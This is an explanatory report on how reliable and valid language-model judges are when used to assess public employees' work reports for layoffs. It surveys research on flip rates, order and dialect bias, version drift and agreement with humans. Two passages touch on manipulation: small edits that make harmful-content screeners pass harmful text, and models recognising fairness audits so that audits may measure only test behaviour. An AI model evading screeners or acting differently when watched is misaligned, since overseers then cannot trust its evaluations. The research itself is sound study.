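Suppose two licensing clerks, in Denver and Tampa, send identical bullets. The Denver office is legally required to decide applications within 30 days. It has a long backlog, and nobody else there knows the work. The Tampa office moved most applications online last year, and three colleagues can handle the rest. The agency needs the clerk in Denver and could manage without the one in Tampa. No reader, however intelligent, could distinguish the two jobs using only the bullets.

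A model with access to search could find the 30-day rule, and an agency could give it the staffing and backlog figures. That would work much better, but the model's verdicts would then depend almost entirely on the extra records, so the agency could run the same analysis without asking either clerk for a report.

The choice of which jobs to cut also depends on political priorities. *Guidance on Collective Bargaining in Connection with RIFs* (Ezell, 2025) tells agencies that they have discretion over which positions to include in a reduction in force, the federal term for layoffs. Within the limits that Congress sets, officials may decide that one service matters less than another. Until they decide, there is no correct answer about which positions to cut for a model to find. In their account of performance, Campbell and Wiernik similarly say that people with the authority to set an organisation's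 goals have to approve them before anyone can say which actions serve those goals.

### A safety inspector's quiet week

A government workplace safety inspector might send the five bullets below, all of them true, after a week with no accidents in the district.

| Bullet | What the reader can't tell | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected four warehouses and found no serious violations | Whether the sites were safe or the inspector missed something | Inspection files, photographs and a repeat visit by a colleague to a sample of sites |
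| Confirmed that a factory had repaired a machine guard | How dangerous the fault was and whether the repair works | The original citation, test results and the factory's injury history |
| Answered 11 questions from employers | Whether the advice was right | Emails and call notes, checked against the regulations |
| Drafted two inspection reports | Whether they were accurate and on time | The drafts, the supervisor's corrections and the deadlines |
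| Attended a day of training on chemical hazards | Whether the job required it | Training rules and the list of sites assigned to the inspector |

A week without accidents is very weak evidence about the inspector. Suppose the district has five serious accidents a year under a good inspector and ten under a poor one, scattered at random. The good inspector would have an accident-free week about 91% of the time, and the poor one about 83%. A manager who initially thought the two equally likely should be only about 52% confident after a quiet week that the inspector is the good one. Years of accident data would be stronger evidence, but they would also reflect which industries are in the district.

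To decide whether the agency needs the post, an official would have to know how often the law requires inspections, how many sites are overdue, whether neighbouring inspectors have the time and qualifications to inspect them, and how much risk the agency's leaders will accept. The bullets include none of this, and the inspector may not know all of it. Once the official has the records, the bullets mainly help in deciding which files to open first.

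## What changes the verdict when the work has not changed

An agency that uses the bullets only to decide which files to open first still assumes that the same work will get the same verdict, whoever wrote it up and whenever the model ran. Researchers test this by keeping the work identical, changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two reports or the name at the top, and counting how often the verdict changes.

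### Flip rates

That count is the flip rate, and it has two common forms. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it for reruns of an identical prompt as the share of runs that disagree with the most common answer. If 45 of 50 runs return "critical", the flip rate is 10%. For a deliberate change, such as swapping the order of two reports, it is the share of cases whose verdict changes.

Suppose a payroll clerk reports in bullet points that she processed 212 timesheets, corrected nine errors before payday, answered questions about overtime, updated leave records and trained a new colleague. An agency runs four versions of her report through a model judge, 20 times each. The results below are invented.

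| Version of the same five bullets | Runs returning "critical" | Runs returning "non-critical" | Flip rate across reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own words | 17 | 3 | 15% |
| Polished by a chatbot, with no facts added | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Padded with phrases about supporting the mission | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| The same facts in a non-native speaker's English | 7 | 13 | 35% |

One of the three rewrites reverses the majority verdict. If the agency had run her own version only once, she would have had a 15% chance of a "non-critical" verdict.

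To tell noise from bias, the agency would need many reports and a record of which way each verdict moved. Suppose it rewrites 100 reports in non-native English and 20 verdicts change. The flip rate is 20% whether ten verdicts move up and ten down or all 20 move down, but only the second result puts non-native writers as a group at a disadvantage.

A judge can have a low flip rate and still be invalid, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether seven judges also changed their verdicts when they should. They made small edits to scientific claims, and human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach its evidence. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that caused overreach. They detected increases in a claim's scope more often than increases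 in its certainty. A judge with this weakness might catch a change from "inspected four warehouses" to "inspected every warehouse" but miss one from "the repair seems to hold" to "the repair holds".

### Rerunning, rewording and reordering

How often reruns disagree depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to pick the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the typical question flipped less often, with medians of 4% and 6%. Just over a quarter of the questions had flip rates above 20%. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied between runs, so order may explain some of the flips. A temperature of zero reduced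 the flips but didn't eliminate them, possibly because of how servers group requests and round off numbers.

Newer, larger models can be more consistent from one run to the next. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models review about two dozen papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and then ran four of the models again. On the second run, two Claude models each switched between accept and reject on one paper, and two Gemini models did so on three and five papers. Variation between runs is therefore a fairly small problem for some current models, but nearly all of its effect is on people close to the cut-off.

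Verdicts also change when someone rewords the criterion without changing its meaning. When Yagubyan replaced a prompt with an equivalent one, the majority outcome changed in 25% of the cases tested. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays and then paraphrased the marking criteria. In Portuguese, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.89), but in English it changed considerably (0.56). These shifts are in addition to any problems caused by vagueness in the criterion itself, such as the undefined "DEI" in the NEH prompt.

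Telling a model how many cases should pass may not help either. When Guo added that about 30% of papers are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 went from rating 82% of papers as acceptable to 92%, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%. An official who wrote "about 5% of posts are unnecessary" into a prompt might not get a list of that length.

If an agency puts several reports in one prompt, their order can also affect the verdicts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models rank groups of four job applicants, borrowers or emergency patients. The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place on average, which is small but comparable to or larger than any effect of the candidates' names. Other models show much stronger effects. *Reliability without Validity* showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no order bias would choose the first answer half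 the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.2 percentage points away from half, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away and Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B was 19.2. The paper also found that swapping the answers changed the typical judge's verdict on 9% of items in an easier test and 17% in a harder one. If the prompt always listed staff alphabetically, order bias would help or hurt the same people every week.

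The required form of answer can create a difference where the model found almost none. In Yagubyan's study, the two models scored competing answers only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on average, on a ten-point scale, yet they still picked winners. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models tied every group of candidates whose qualifications were identical. If the researchers had forbidden ties, position would have been the only systematic basis for ranking those candidates. An agency forbids ties in the same way when it tells a model to name the weakest tenth of a uniformly good team.

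A scale can also lose information. Guo's 20 models could rate a paper from 1 to 4, but they gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. When nearly every case gets one of two neighbouring scores, the outcome depends on where a particular model sets the boundary between them.

### A new model version

That line can move a long way when the provider releases a new version. Guo gave different versions the same papers, review form and prompt. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, rated 62% acceptable, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 10% acceptable. The verdict worsened for 95 papers and improved for none. On 60 papers, Google's models shifted about as much, from 68% acceptable with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

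In Guo's smaller main sample, a rule that flagged every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with the older Opus and 21 of 24 with the newer one. Human reviewers rated those papers acceptable in 31% of reviews, so the older version was much more lenient than they were and the newer one much harsher. If an agency's system behaved the same way, a software update could flag most of its staff even though their work had not changed.

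Guo traced part of the shift by removing the scores from the written reviews and having both Opus versions rate what remained. The newer version's criticisms alone lowered the share of papers rated acceptable by 35 percentage points. After a rewrite that kept each technical point but removed evaluative wording, the drop was still 24 points. The rewritten reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for the newer version and 12 for the older one. A separate model checked these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's. So the newer version seems to have found more real faults without many more false ones. That makes it more useful for improving a paper, but a cut-off chosen for the older version no longer sets the same standard.

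Rankings changed less than ratings between the two versions. Their acceptance rates on 57 papers differed by 44 points, but their estimates of each paper's percentile still had a correlation of 0.73. Verdicts would change less at an agency that ranked its staff than at one with a fixed cut-off, although with a correlation of 0.73 many people could still move in or out of the bottom tenth.

Updating a model can make it a harsher or more lenient judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked out of 1,000. Each update shifted the average mark by between 19 and 133 points. One update to Anthropic's Sonnet raised marks by 45 points, and the next lowered them by 133. Switching to another company's model can shift marks even more. The harshest and most lenient of the 12 judges were 219 points apart, although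 all 12 had about the same correlation with human marks, the usual measure of agreement.

The agency may not know that the provider has changed the service. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes the settings, filters or infrastructure around a model, from product drift, in which it replaces the model or redirects requests to another one. In both cases the name the customer uses can stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible example. In May 2026, an experiment found that GPT-4o, acting as evaluator, strongly influenced AI agents that adapt to feedback. A repeat in June with the same dated version of GPT-4o found no influence. The paper infers an unannounced update, but this is a single case and the researchers could not see inside the service.

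### An audit of eight judges on four datasets

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested whether upgrades and panels make model judges more reliable. The audit compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with four successive releases from the company MiniMax.

All four datasets included reference verdicts. LLMBar had 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead a judge, and PandaLM had 894 pairs on general topics. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, supplied 1,997 pairs. Judge's Verdict had 200 answers to technical questions, each graded on three levels.

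Most upgrades made no reliable difference. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests comparing a judge with the next model in its line, and only two showed a gain that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both gains were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the second smallest, where accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release reliably beat the one before it, and no judge came first on every dataset. These results are compatible with Guo's because most of the tests had judges pick the better of two answers, and a harsh judge and a lenient one can agree on that while disagreeing about how many answers are good enough.

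More accurate judges were also more consistent. Swapping the order of two LLMBar answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts but only 11.7% to 14.7% of those from the MiniMax models. Sensitivity to harmless padding fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. But even MiniMax's newest release changed about one verdict in seven when only the order changed.

A panel of judges helps when its members make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues polled the same model several times and found that its votes were far from independent. On LLMBar, the errors of repeated Qwen3 runs had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972, so the runs nearly always failed on the same items. For MiniMax models the correlation was 0.664 to 0.706. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote,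 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels that combined different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

A standard formula estimates how many independent scores would be as informative as the average of *k* correlated ones: *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five scores are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones if the correlation is 0.95, and about 1.3 if it is 0.7. So an official who reports that "five out of five AI reviewers agreed" may have little more evidence than one review would give.

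Letting two judges debate produced larger changes that are hard to interpret. A small Qwen3 model paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy on LLMBar, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's answers. The software also counted any unreadable first-round answer as a vote for the first option, and the researchers had no log of how often that happened.

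### Length, grammar and dialect

Bias toward longer answers used to be a standard complaint about model judges, and research from 2023 found large effects. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no link between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 models. Yang and colleagues still found some sensitivity to length, but they tested this differently, by adding filler to an answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. An employee who doesn't know which model will evaluate a report therefore can't tell whether padding it will help or hurt.

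Grammar and phrasing affect verdicts more in some kinds of text than in others. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, altered the style of 180 student answers without changing whether they were correct. Non-native phrasing lowered essay scores by 1.35 points in one reported result and 0.90 in another, but most of the style changes made no significant difference to scores in mathematics and programming. A free-text work report is more like an essay than a mathematics or programming answer, so the larger effect probably applies to it.

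Research on other languages and tests has mixed results. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found that six models rated non-native Japanese lower, as native speakers do, though less strongly. But *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a specially trained GPT-3.5 was more lenient than human markers towards English essays by native speakers of Chinese, French, Spanish and, most of all, German.

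The effects of dialect are larger and more consistent. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on 15 short self-introductions, each written with the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models were less likely to call the dialect version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to call its writer hireable, by about 30 points.

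The first figure partly reflects the question, since many people understand "professional" to mean formal English. The second is more worrying because the writers had described identical backgrounds. Törnberg applied dialect features systematically, so an ordinary bullet point with one or two of them would probably be judged less harshly. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models similarly associated both this dialect and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard English with the same meaning.

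Comparing people directly can make this worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent in the two varieties of English. Three models, including GPT-4o-mini, generally rated the dialect tweets less favourably, and the gap widened when both versions appeared in one prompt. The gap did not widen consistently in other Llama models that the researchers tried. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, but an agency that ranks reports side by side would need to rule out the same effect in its own system.

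### Names and status

Researchers usually test the effect of names with paired résumés, a method borrowed from field experiments on employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

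The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured the White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment found among large US employers. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or one in the opposite direction of at most 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

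Other audits also show that the direction of bias varies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Rozado's evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly every model preferred women. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored a résumé lower when researchers added a name, and others scored it higher. We therefore can't assume from findings about 2023 models that a current model will penalise women or Black employees. Favouring them would also be unfair, since the candidates in each pair were equally qualified.

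In the newest of these tests, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applications, loans and emergency triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White and minority names showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Ratings of applicants with Black names were slightly higher, by 0.047 on a five-point scale, but this difference was too small to be significant after the correction. The experiment was sensitive enough to rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one earlier research had reported, but not in lending or triage.

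That null result is not enough to justify using the models to judge staff, for two reasons. First, when the profiles in a group were identical except for one personal detail, the models described the request, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised groups for their ranking results, but a simple audit that only swaps names might measure only how models behave in tests. Second, hiring questions may be a special case. In a separate experiment with names, Törnberg found that all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable, by an average of 3 percentage points, but 18 rated them as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6. Developers may have trained models to avoid the most obvious form of discrimination without removing the stereotypes behind it. A prompt about diligence or commitment is closer to a question about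 self-discipline than to one about hireability, and an agency would have to test its own results for adverse impact to find out whether the differences accumulate.

An author's status can change a model's verdict, just as a name can. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers in which models gave higher ratings to papers attributed to prominent men or to authors at elite universities than to the same papers without names. In a work report, a senior job title or a well-known office in the signature might signal status in the same way.

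### Text that resembles the model's own

Employees who draft their reports with a chatbot may gain an advantage if the judge is the same model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, and had several models write their own versions. After controlling for quality, they measured a 67% to 82% preference for the model's own version across the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

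Part of this may be a general preference for machine-polished prose. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own résumés to human ones but did not consistently prefer them to those from other models. DeepSeek-V3, however, preferred its own to those from both of the other models named in the results.

Researchers disagree about how much true self-preference exists. Models may favour their own answers because they recognise their own style or because they find the text predictable. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of the measured effect arises because a judge is uncertain which answer is better. Correcting for this uncertainty removed nearly 99% of the apparent bias on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference on a general multiple-choice test. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight judges ranked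 their own answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the author is a weak safeguard.

None of these studies tested weekly work reports. The résumé results are the closest evidence, and the same effect could be tested by having the agency's approved chatbot polish reports written without AI, without adding facts, and comparing the scores of the two versions.

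### What the remedies fix

A fixed rubric, with written criteria and a defined scale that apply to everyone, stops officials from rewording the question for different people and gives outsiders something to test. It doesn't protect against a change of model, because Guo's results shifted even when the prompt stayed the same. It also does little about self-preference. Seven of the eight medical judges still showed it when researchers removed the rubric, and other work has found it even with objective criteria. Telling the model to be fair is also unreliable, because the penalties that Jadhav measured persisted despite such instructions.

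An agency can deal with order bias by running each comparison in both orders, accepting a verdict only when the two runs agree, and sending the rest to a person. With MiniMax's newest model, about 15% of the LLMBar pairs would have gone to a person. Scoring one report at a time avoids both order bias and the side-by-side dialect effect, but the result then depends more on the model's harshness, the trait that changes most between versions.

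Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but not a bias that affects every run. If each run has a bias of *b* and a random error of typical size *s*, the average of *k* runs still has a bias of *b*, while its random error shrinks to *s*/√*k*. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the result of 50 runs with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable questions.

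Suppose an agency flags everyone who scores below 3.0, and two clerks do work that deserves a 3.2. The model's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.6, and it marks one clerk down by 0.5 because of her English. With a single run, she has a 69% chance of being flagged and her colleague has a 37% chance. If the agency averages nine runs, her chance rises to 93% and his falls to 16%. Averaging helps the clerk whose scores were unbiased, but it makes the unfair flag on the other almost certain. It also makes that flag look better supported, because the nine runs will mostly agree.

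Using several models removes only the biases that they don't share. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference for machine-written résumés by 17% to 63% across the models they tested, by adding models that were worse at recognising their own text and telling the judge to ignore who wrote each résumé. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family or ones that behave similarly, so three models from one company make a poor panel. Even averaging the scores of all 19 models Törnberg tested would not remove the penalty for African American Vernacular English, because every one of them marked it down.

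Removing names, job titles and office addresses takes little effort and prevents the model from reacting to them directly, but it can still react to the writing itself. According to the research on non-native Japanese, screening would still downgrade non-native writers after identity cues were removed. Kondapally and colleagues tried retraining a model to give both dialects the same scores. This reduced the gap on some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but it did not work consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

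A form with numbers and fixed categories would remove most differences in style, and Jadhav's results for mathematics and programming suggest that it would help. But the form could also hide real differences between jobs, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's template could.

To guard against version changes, an agency can specify an exact version in its contract and keep an anchor set, a fixed collection of reports that people have already judged. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that any shift in the model's scores for these reports must come from the model, because the reports and the human judgements never change. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change needed about 100. Specifying a version works only while the provider keeps it running, and one of the 12 models became unavailable partway through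 the research. An anchor set can also help the agency correct an overall shift towards harsher or more lenient scores, but the corrected scores are only as good as the human judgements in the set.

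## Whether a model's verdicts match good human judgement

Anyone who uses an anchor set assumes that its human judgements are sound and that the model can match them. Developers usually report the match as raw agreement, the share of cases in which the model and the human give the same verdict. That figure is misleading when one verdict is rare, as a flag for dismissal should be.

### Why 92% agreement can mean very little

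Suppose a panel of experienced managers reads 1,000 work reports and flags 50. A model also flags 50, but only 10 reports are on both lists.

| | Model flags | Model doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Panel doesn't flag | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model and the panel agree on 920 reports, or 92%, but neither flagged 910 of those. A program that never flagged anyone would agree with the panel 95% of the time. The panel would reject 40 of the model's 50 flags, and the model missed 40 of the 50 reports that the panel flagged.

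Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). It is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

In the example, two raters who each flagged 5% of reports at random would both flag a report 0.25% of the time (0.05²) and both pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95²). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, compared with 0 for the program that never flags anyone.

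The same 92% agreement would be impressive if flags were common. If the panel and the model each flagged half the reports, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. Kappa combines two kinds of error into one number, so an agency that reports it should also publish the four counts behind it.

### Where the claim that models match people comes from

The claim that model judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other comes from a comparison of chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected six models' answers to 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

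Leaving out ties makes a big difference to the agreement rate because it removes about a third of the comparisons, including those in which GPT-4 changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. With all comparisons included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people. Agreement also depended on how far apart the chatbots were in quality, which matters here because a cut-off for dismissal creates many close cases. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on nearly 100% of untied comparisons between a strong chatbot and a weak one, but on only about 70% when the two were close.

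More recent models get similar results on the same questions. In *Reliability without Validity*, 21 judges had raw agreement of 79% to 85% with people but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap, can't account for most of it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about one third, 85% raw agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap is probably due to ties, which the raw figure leaves out and the kappa apparently includes.

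Human raters don't do much better. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that they agreed 82.7% of the time on this test, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478. Alpha is similar to kappa but also works with more than two raters and ordered scales, and researchers commonly want at least 0.67. So the original claim holds up for chatbot preferences, partly because people disagree about them so much.

The gap between good and bad judges is much wider on questions with an objectively correct answer. *Reliability without Validity* also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 such items, and found kappas from 0.27 for the weakest model to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models at matching people's preferences but 20th on JudgeBench. An agency that chose a judge for matching people's preferences could therefore get one that is poor at noticing mistakes.

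Preferring one chatbot answer to another also differs from judging an employee's work. A preference can't really be wrong, although it may change. When Zheng and colleagues showed raters a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, the raters were willing to switch in 34% of cases. But a manager who calls a payroll clerk's work poor can be wrong, and the clerk's files may prove it. Raters can also see the whole chatbot answer, whereas a report on the clerk leaves out most of the clerk's work.

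Developers mostly use these comparisons to rank chatbots, which involves averaging many verdicts, so individual errors tend to cancel out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and models rate how AI systems behave, for example how guarded or deferential they are. For single responses, the correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 depending on the trait. Averaging the ratings for each system raised the correlation substantially. A model that is right about employees on average can still be wrong about the employee facing dismissal.

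### A critique of model judges, and the replies

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, challenges the assumptions that model judges can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, work at scale, and save money.

On the first assumption, the paper argues that a correlation with human scores proves little if the human scores are poor or measure something else. Its main example is SummEval, a widely used collection of summaries with human ratings. The human raters saw five summaries at a time and scored the fluency of each from 1 to 5. Researchers who later tested model judges against those ratings gave the models other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A good correlation under those conditions doesn't show that the model and the people were judging the same quality. Comparing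 a model's score for five bullet points with a supervisor's rating of a whole year's work would raise the same problem, even if both were called "performance".

One reason to doubt models' capability as judges is that they often apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up qualities that should be separate, such as fluency and relevance. They are also easy to manipulate. In research the paper cites on models that screen chatbot output for harmful content, small changes to the text made a model classify up to 100% of the harmful material as harmless.

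When models are used at scale, a judge may not be independent of the model it judges, because the same family of models may now write the training data, help train the next model and then judge it. High scores can then reflect habits the models share. The paper accepts that models are generally cheaper than human raters, but argues that this comparison ignores harm to other people, such as crowdworkers who lose income. For a public agency, the largest such harm would be to the people it wrongly dismissed.

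Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the critique. *LLJ Cards* (2026) comes closest, with guiding questions for using model judges more validly. It uses the same measurement theory as the critique, so it is more an attempt to repair the practice than to defend it.

Newer models provide stronger evidence that verdicts can match human judgement. *SciIntBench* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether AI systems had complied with norms of research integrity. Three people labelled 1,000 of the responses using the same rubric as the models. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority 90.8% of the time (kappa 0.86), and Opus 4.7 agreed 91.5% of the time (kappa 0.87). Those levels of agreement are high, although Opus 4.7 returned no usable verdict on about 4.5% of the full set of responses.

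Some researchers also formally test whether a model can replace a member of a group of human raters. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied this Alternative Annotator Test to two Google models that were judging descriptions of the parts of a neural network. Both passed, each on 50 cases that three graduate students had also rated. The tasks were narrow, but this is a fairer comparison than raw agreement because the model is held to the same standard the human raters meet.

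Legal analysis gave worse results. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three people scored analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases from 1 to 5. The models agreed with one another much more than the people did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but their agreement with the average human score was weak, between 0.16 and 0.33. The models' agreement therefore mainly reflected a scoring pattern that the people didn't share. The human average is also an unreliable standard, because the people agreed so little on exact scores. However, all six raters ranked the three methods of producing the analyses in the same order, so once again the averages were more reliable than the individual verdicts.

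The best current models can match human judgement closely when a clear rule applies and the text contains all the information needed to apply it, so the title of *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is too sweeping for them. The paper's critique is still persuasive about verdicts such as "mission-critical", for which human raters have no shared definition.

### Edits that should have changed the verdict

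A judge can also match people's verdicts on a fixed set of cases but miss the details that ought to decide them. Chen and colleagues designed an August 2026 study to expose this, and found that judges caught only 31.9% of the edits that made a scientific claim overreach. One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then decided whether the edited sentence claimed more than the evidence supported, without knowing which sentence in each pair was the edited one. This left 246 edits that changed the substance and 96 that changed only things like formatting or word order.

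The judges graded how well each claim fitted its evidence. The researchers then set a cut-off for each judge so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits.

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected only 56.1% of the substantive edits, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3%. On average, the judges detected 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. In assessments of work reports, that weakness would favour employees who overstate what they did.

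All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the best current ones may do considerably better. The sentences were also about science. The paper's abstract also includes a result about the effect of demanding accuracy in the prompt, which the researchers had not measured.

Chen and colleagues also examined the human labels that developers use to test judges. They built simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, to guess which of two answers the labels favoured. On four public datasets, the predictors were right for 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes that Zheng and colleagues had collected. Human raters there agreed with one another on 81% of untied pairs, which leaves only about 14 percentage points in which a judge's score could show that it responds to anything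 deeper than style.

Trying to remove such cues can create new ones. In the RewardBench dataset, the preferred answers are generally no longer than the rejected ones, so that a judge can't succeed by favouring length. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

The researchers can't tell whether the people were judging by length or the better answers happened to be longer. An agency would face the same uncertainty with its supervisors' ratings. Before crediting a model with matching those ratings, it should check how closely word count alone matches them.

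### The closest tests to a work report

No published study seems to have tested a model judge on staff appraisals or weekly work reports, though an agency may have run a test privately or a journal outside computer science may have published one. The nearest evidence comes from an employee survey, student applications and research papers.

The survey study, *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers at Amazon. They started with more than 13,000 comments in which full-time workers named one thing they wanted senior leaders to know. They sorted the comments into 70 groups by line of business, and a Claude model summarised each group in three themes, each with a name, a description and a sample quotation. Human raters and five models then scored from 1 to 3 how well each theme's parts fitted together.

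The models agreed with the human ratings 76% to 79% of the time, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.44. They generally agreed more with each other, in one case 91% of the time with a kappa of 0.70. The models sometimes gave full marks to themes in which people had noticed a badly chosen quotation or a missing detail. Bedemariam and colleagues don't report how well the human raters agreed among themselves, so it is hard to say how bad a kappa of 0.44 is. The task was also much easier than judging staff, since the models rated only whether a short summary was coherent, not the original comments or the workers who wrote them.

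*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University's summer research programme had GPT-5.2 score about 1,200 statements of purpose written by applicants. The model gave up to 3 points on each of six criteria, such as initiative and problem solving, and had to support each score with quotations from the statement. Scoring took 4.6 hours and cost $25. One coordinator then reviewed the results in about four hours, work that had previously taken a team several weeks to organise.

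The team also scored the statements with GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini to compare the results with GPT-5.2's. When GPT-5.2 gave an applicant at least 13 points out of 18, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores averaged about 2 points or less. When it gave fewer than 10, the gap averaged 4 points or more. Three strong models might produce closer scores, because GPT-4o tended to score weak statements leniently or inconsistently and the team considered GPT-5-mini inadequate for the task.

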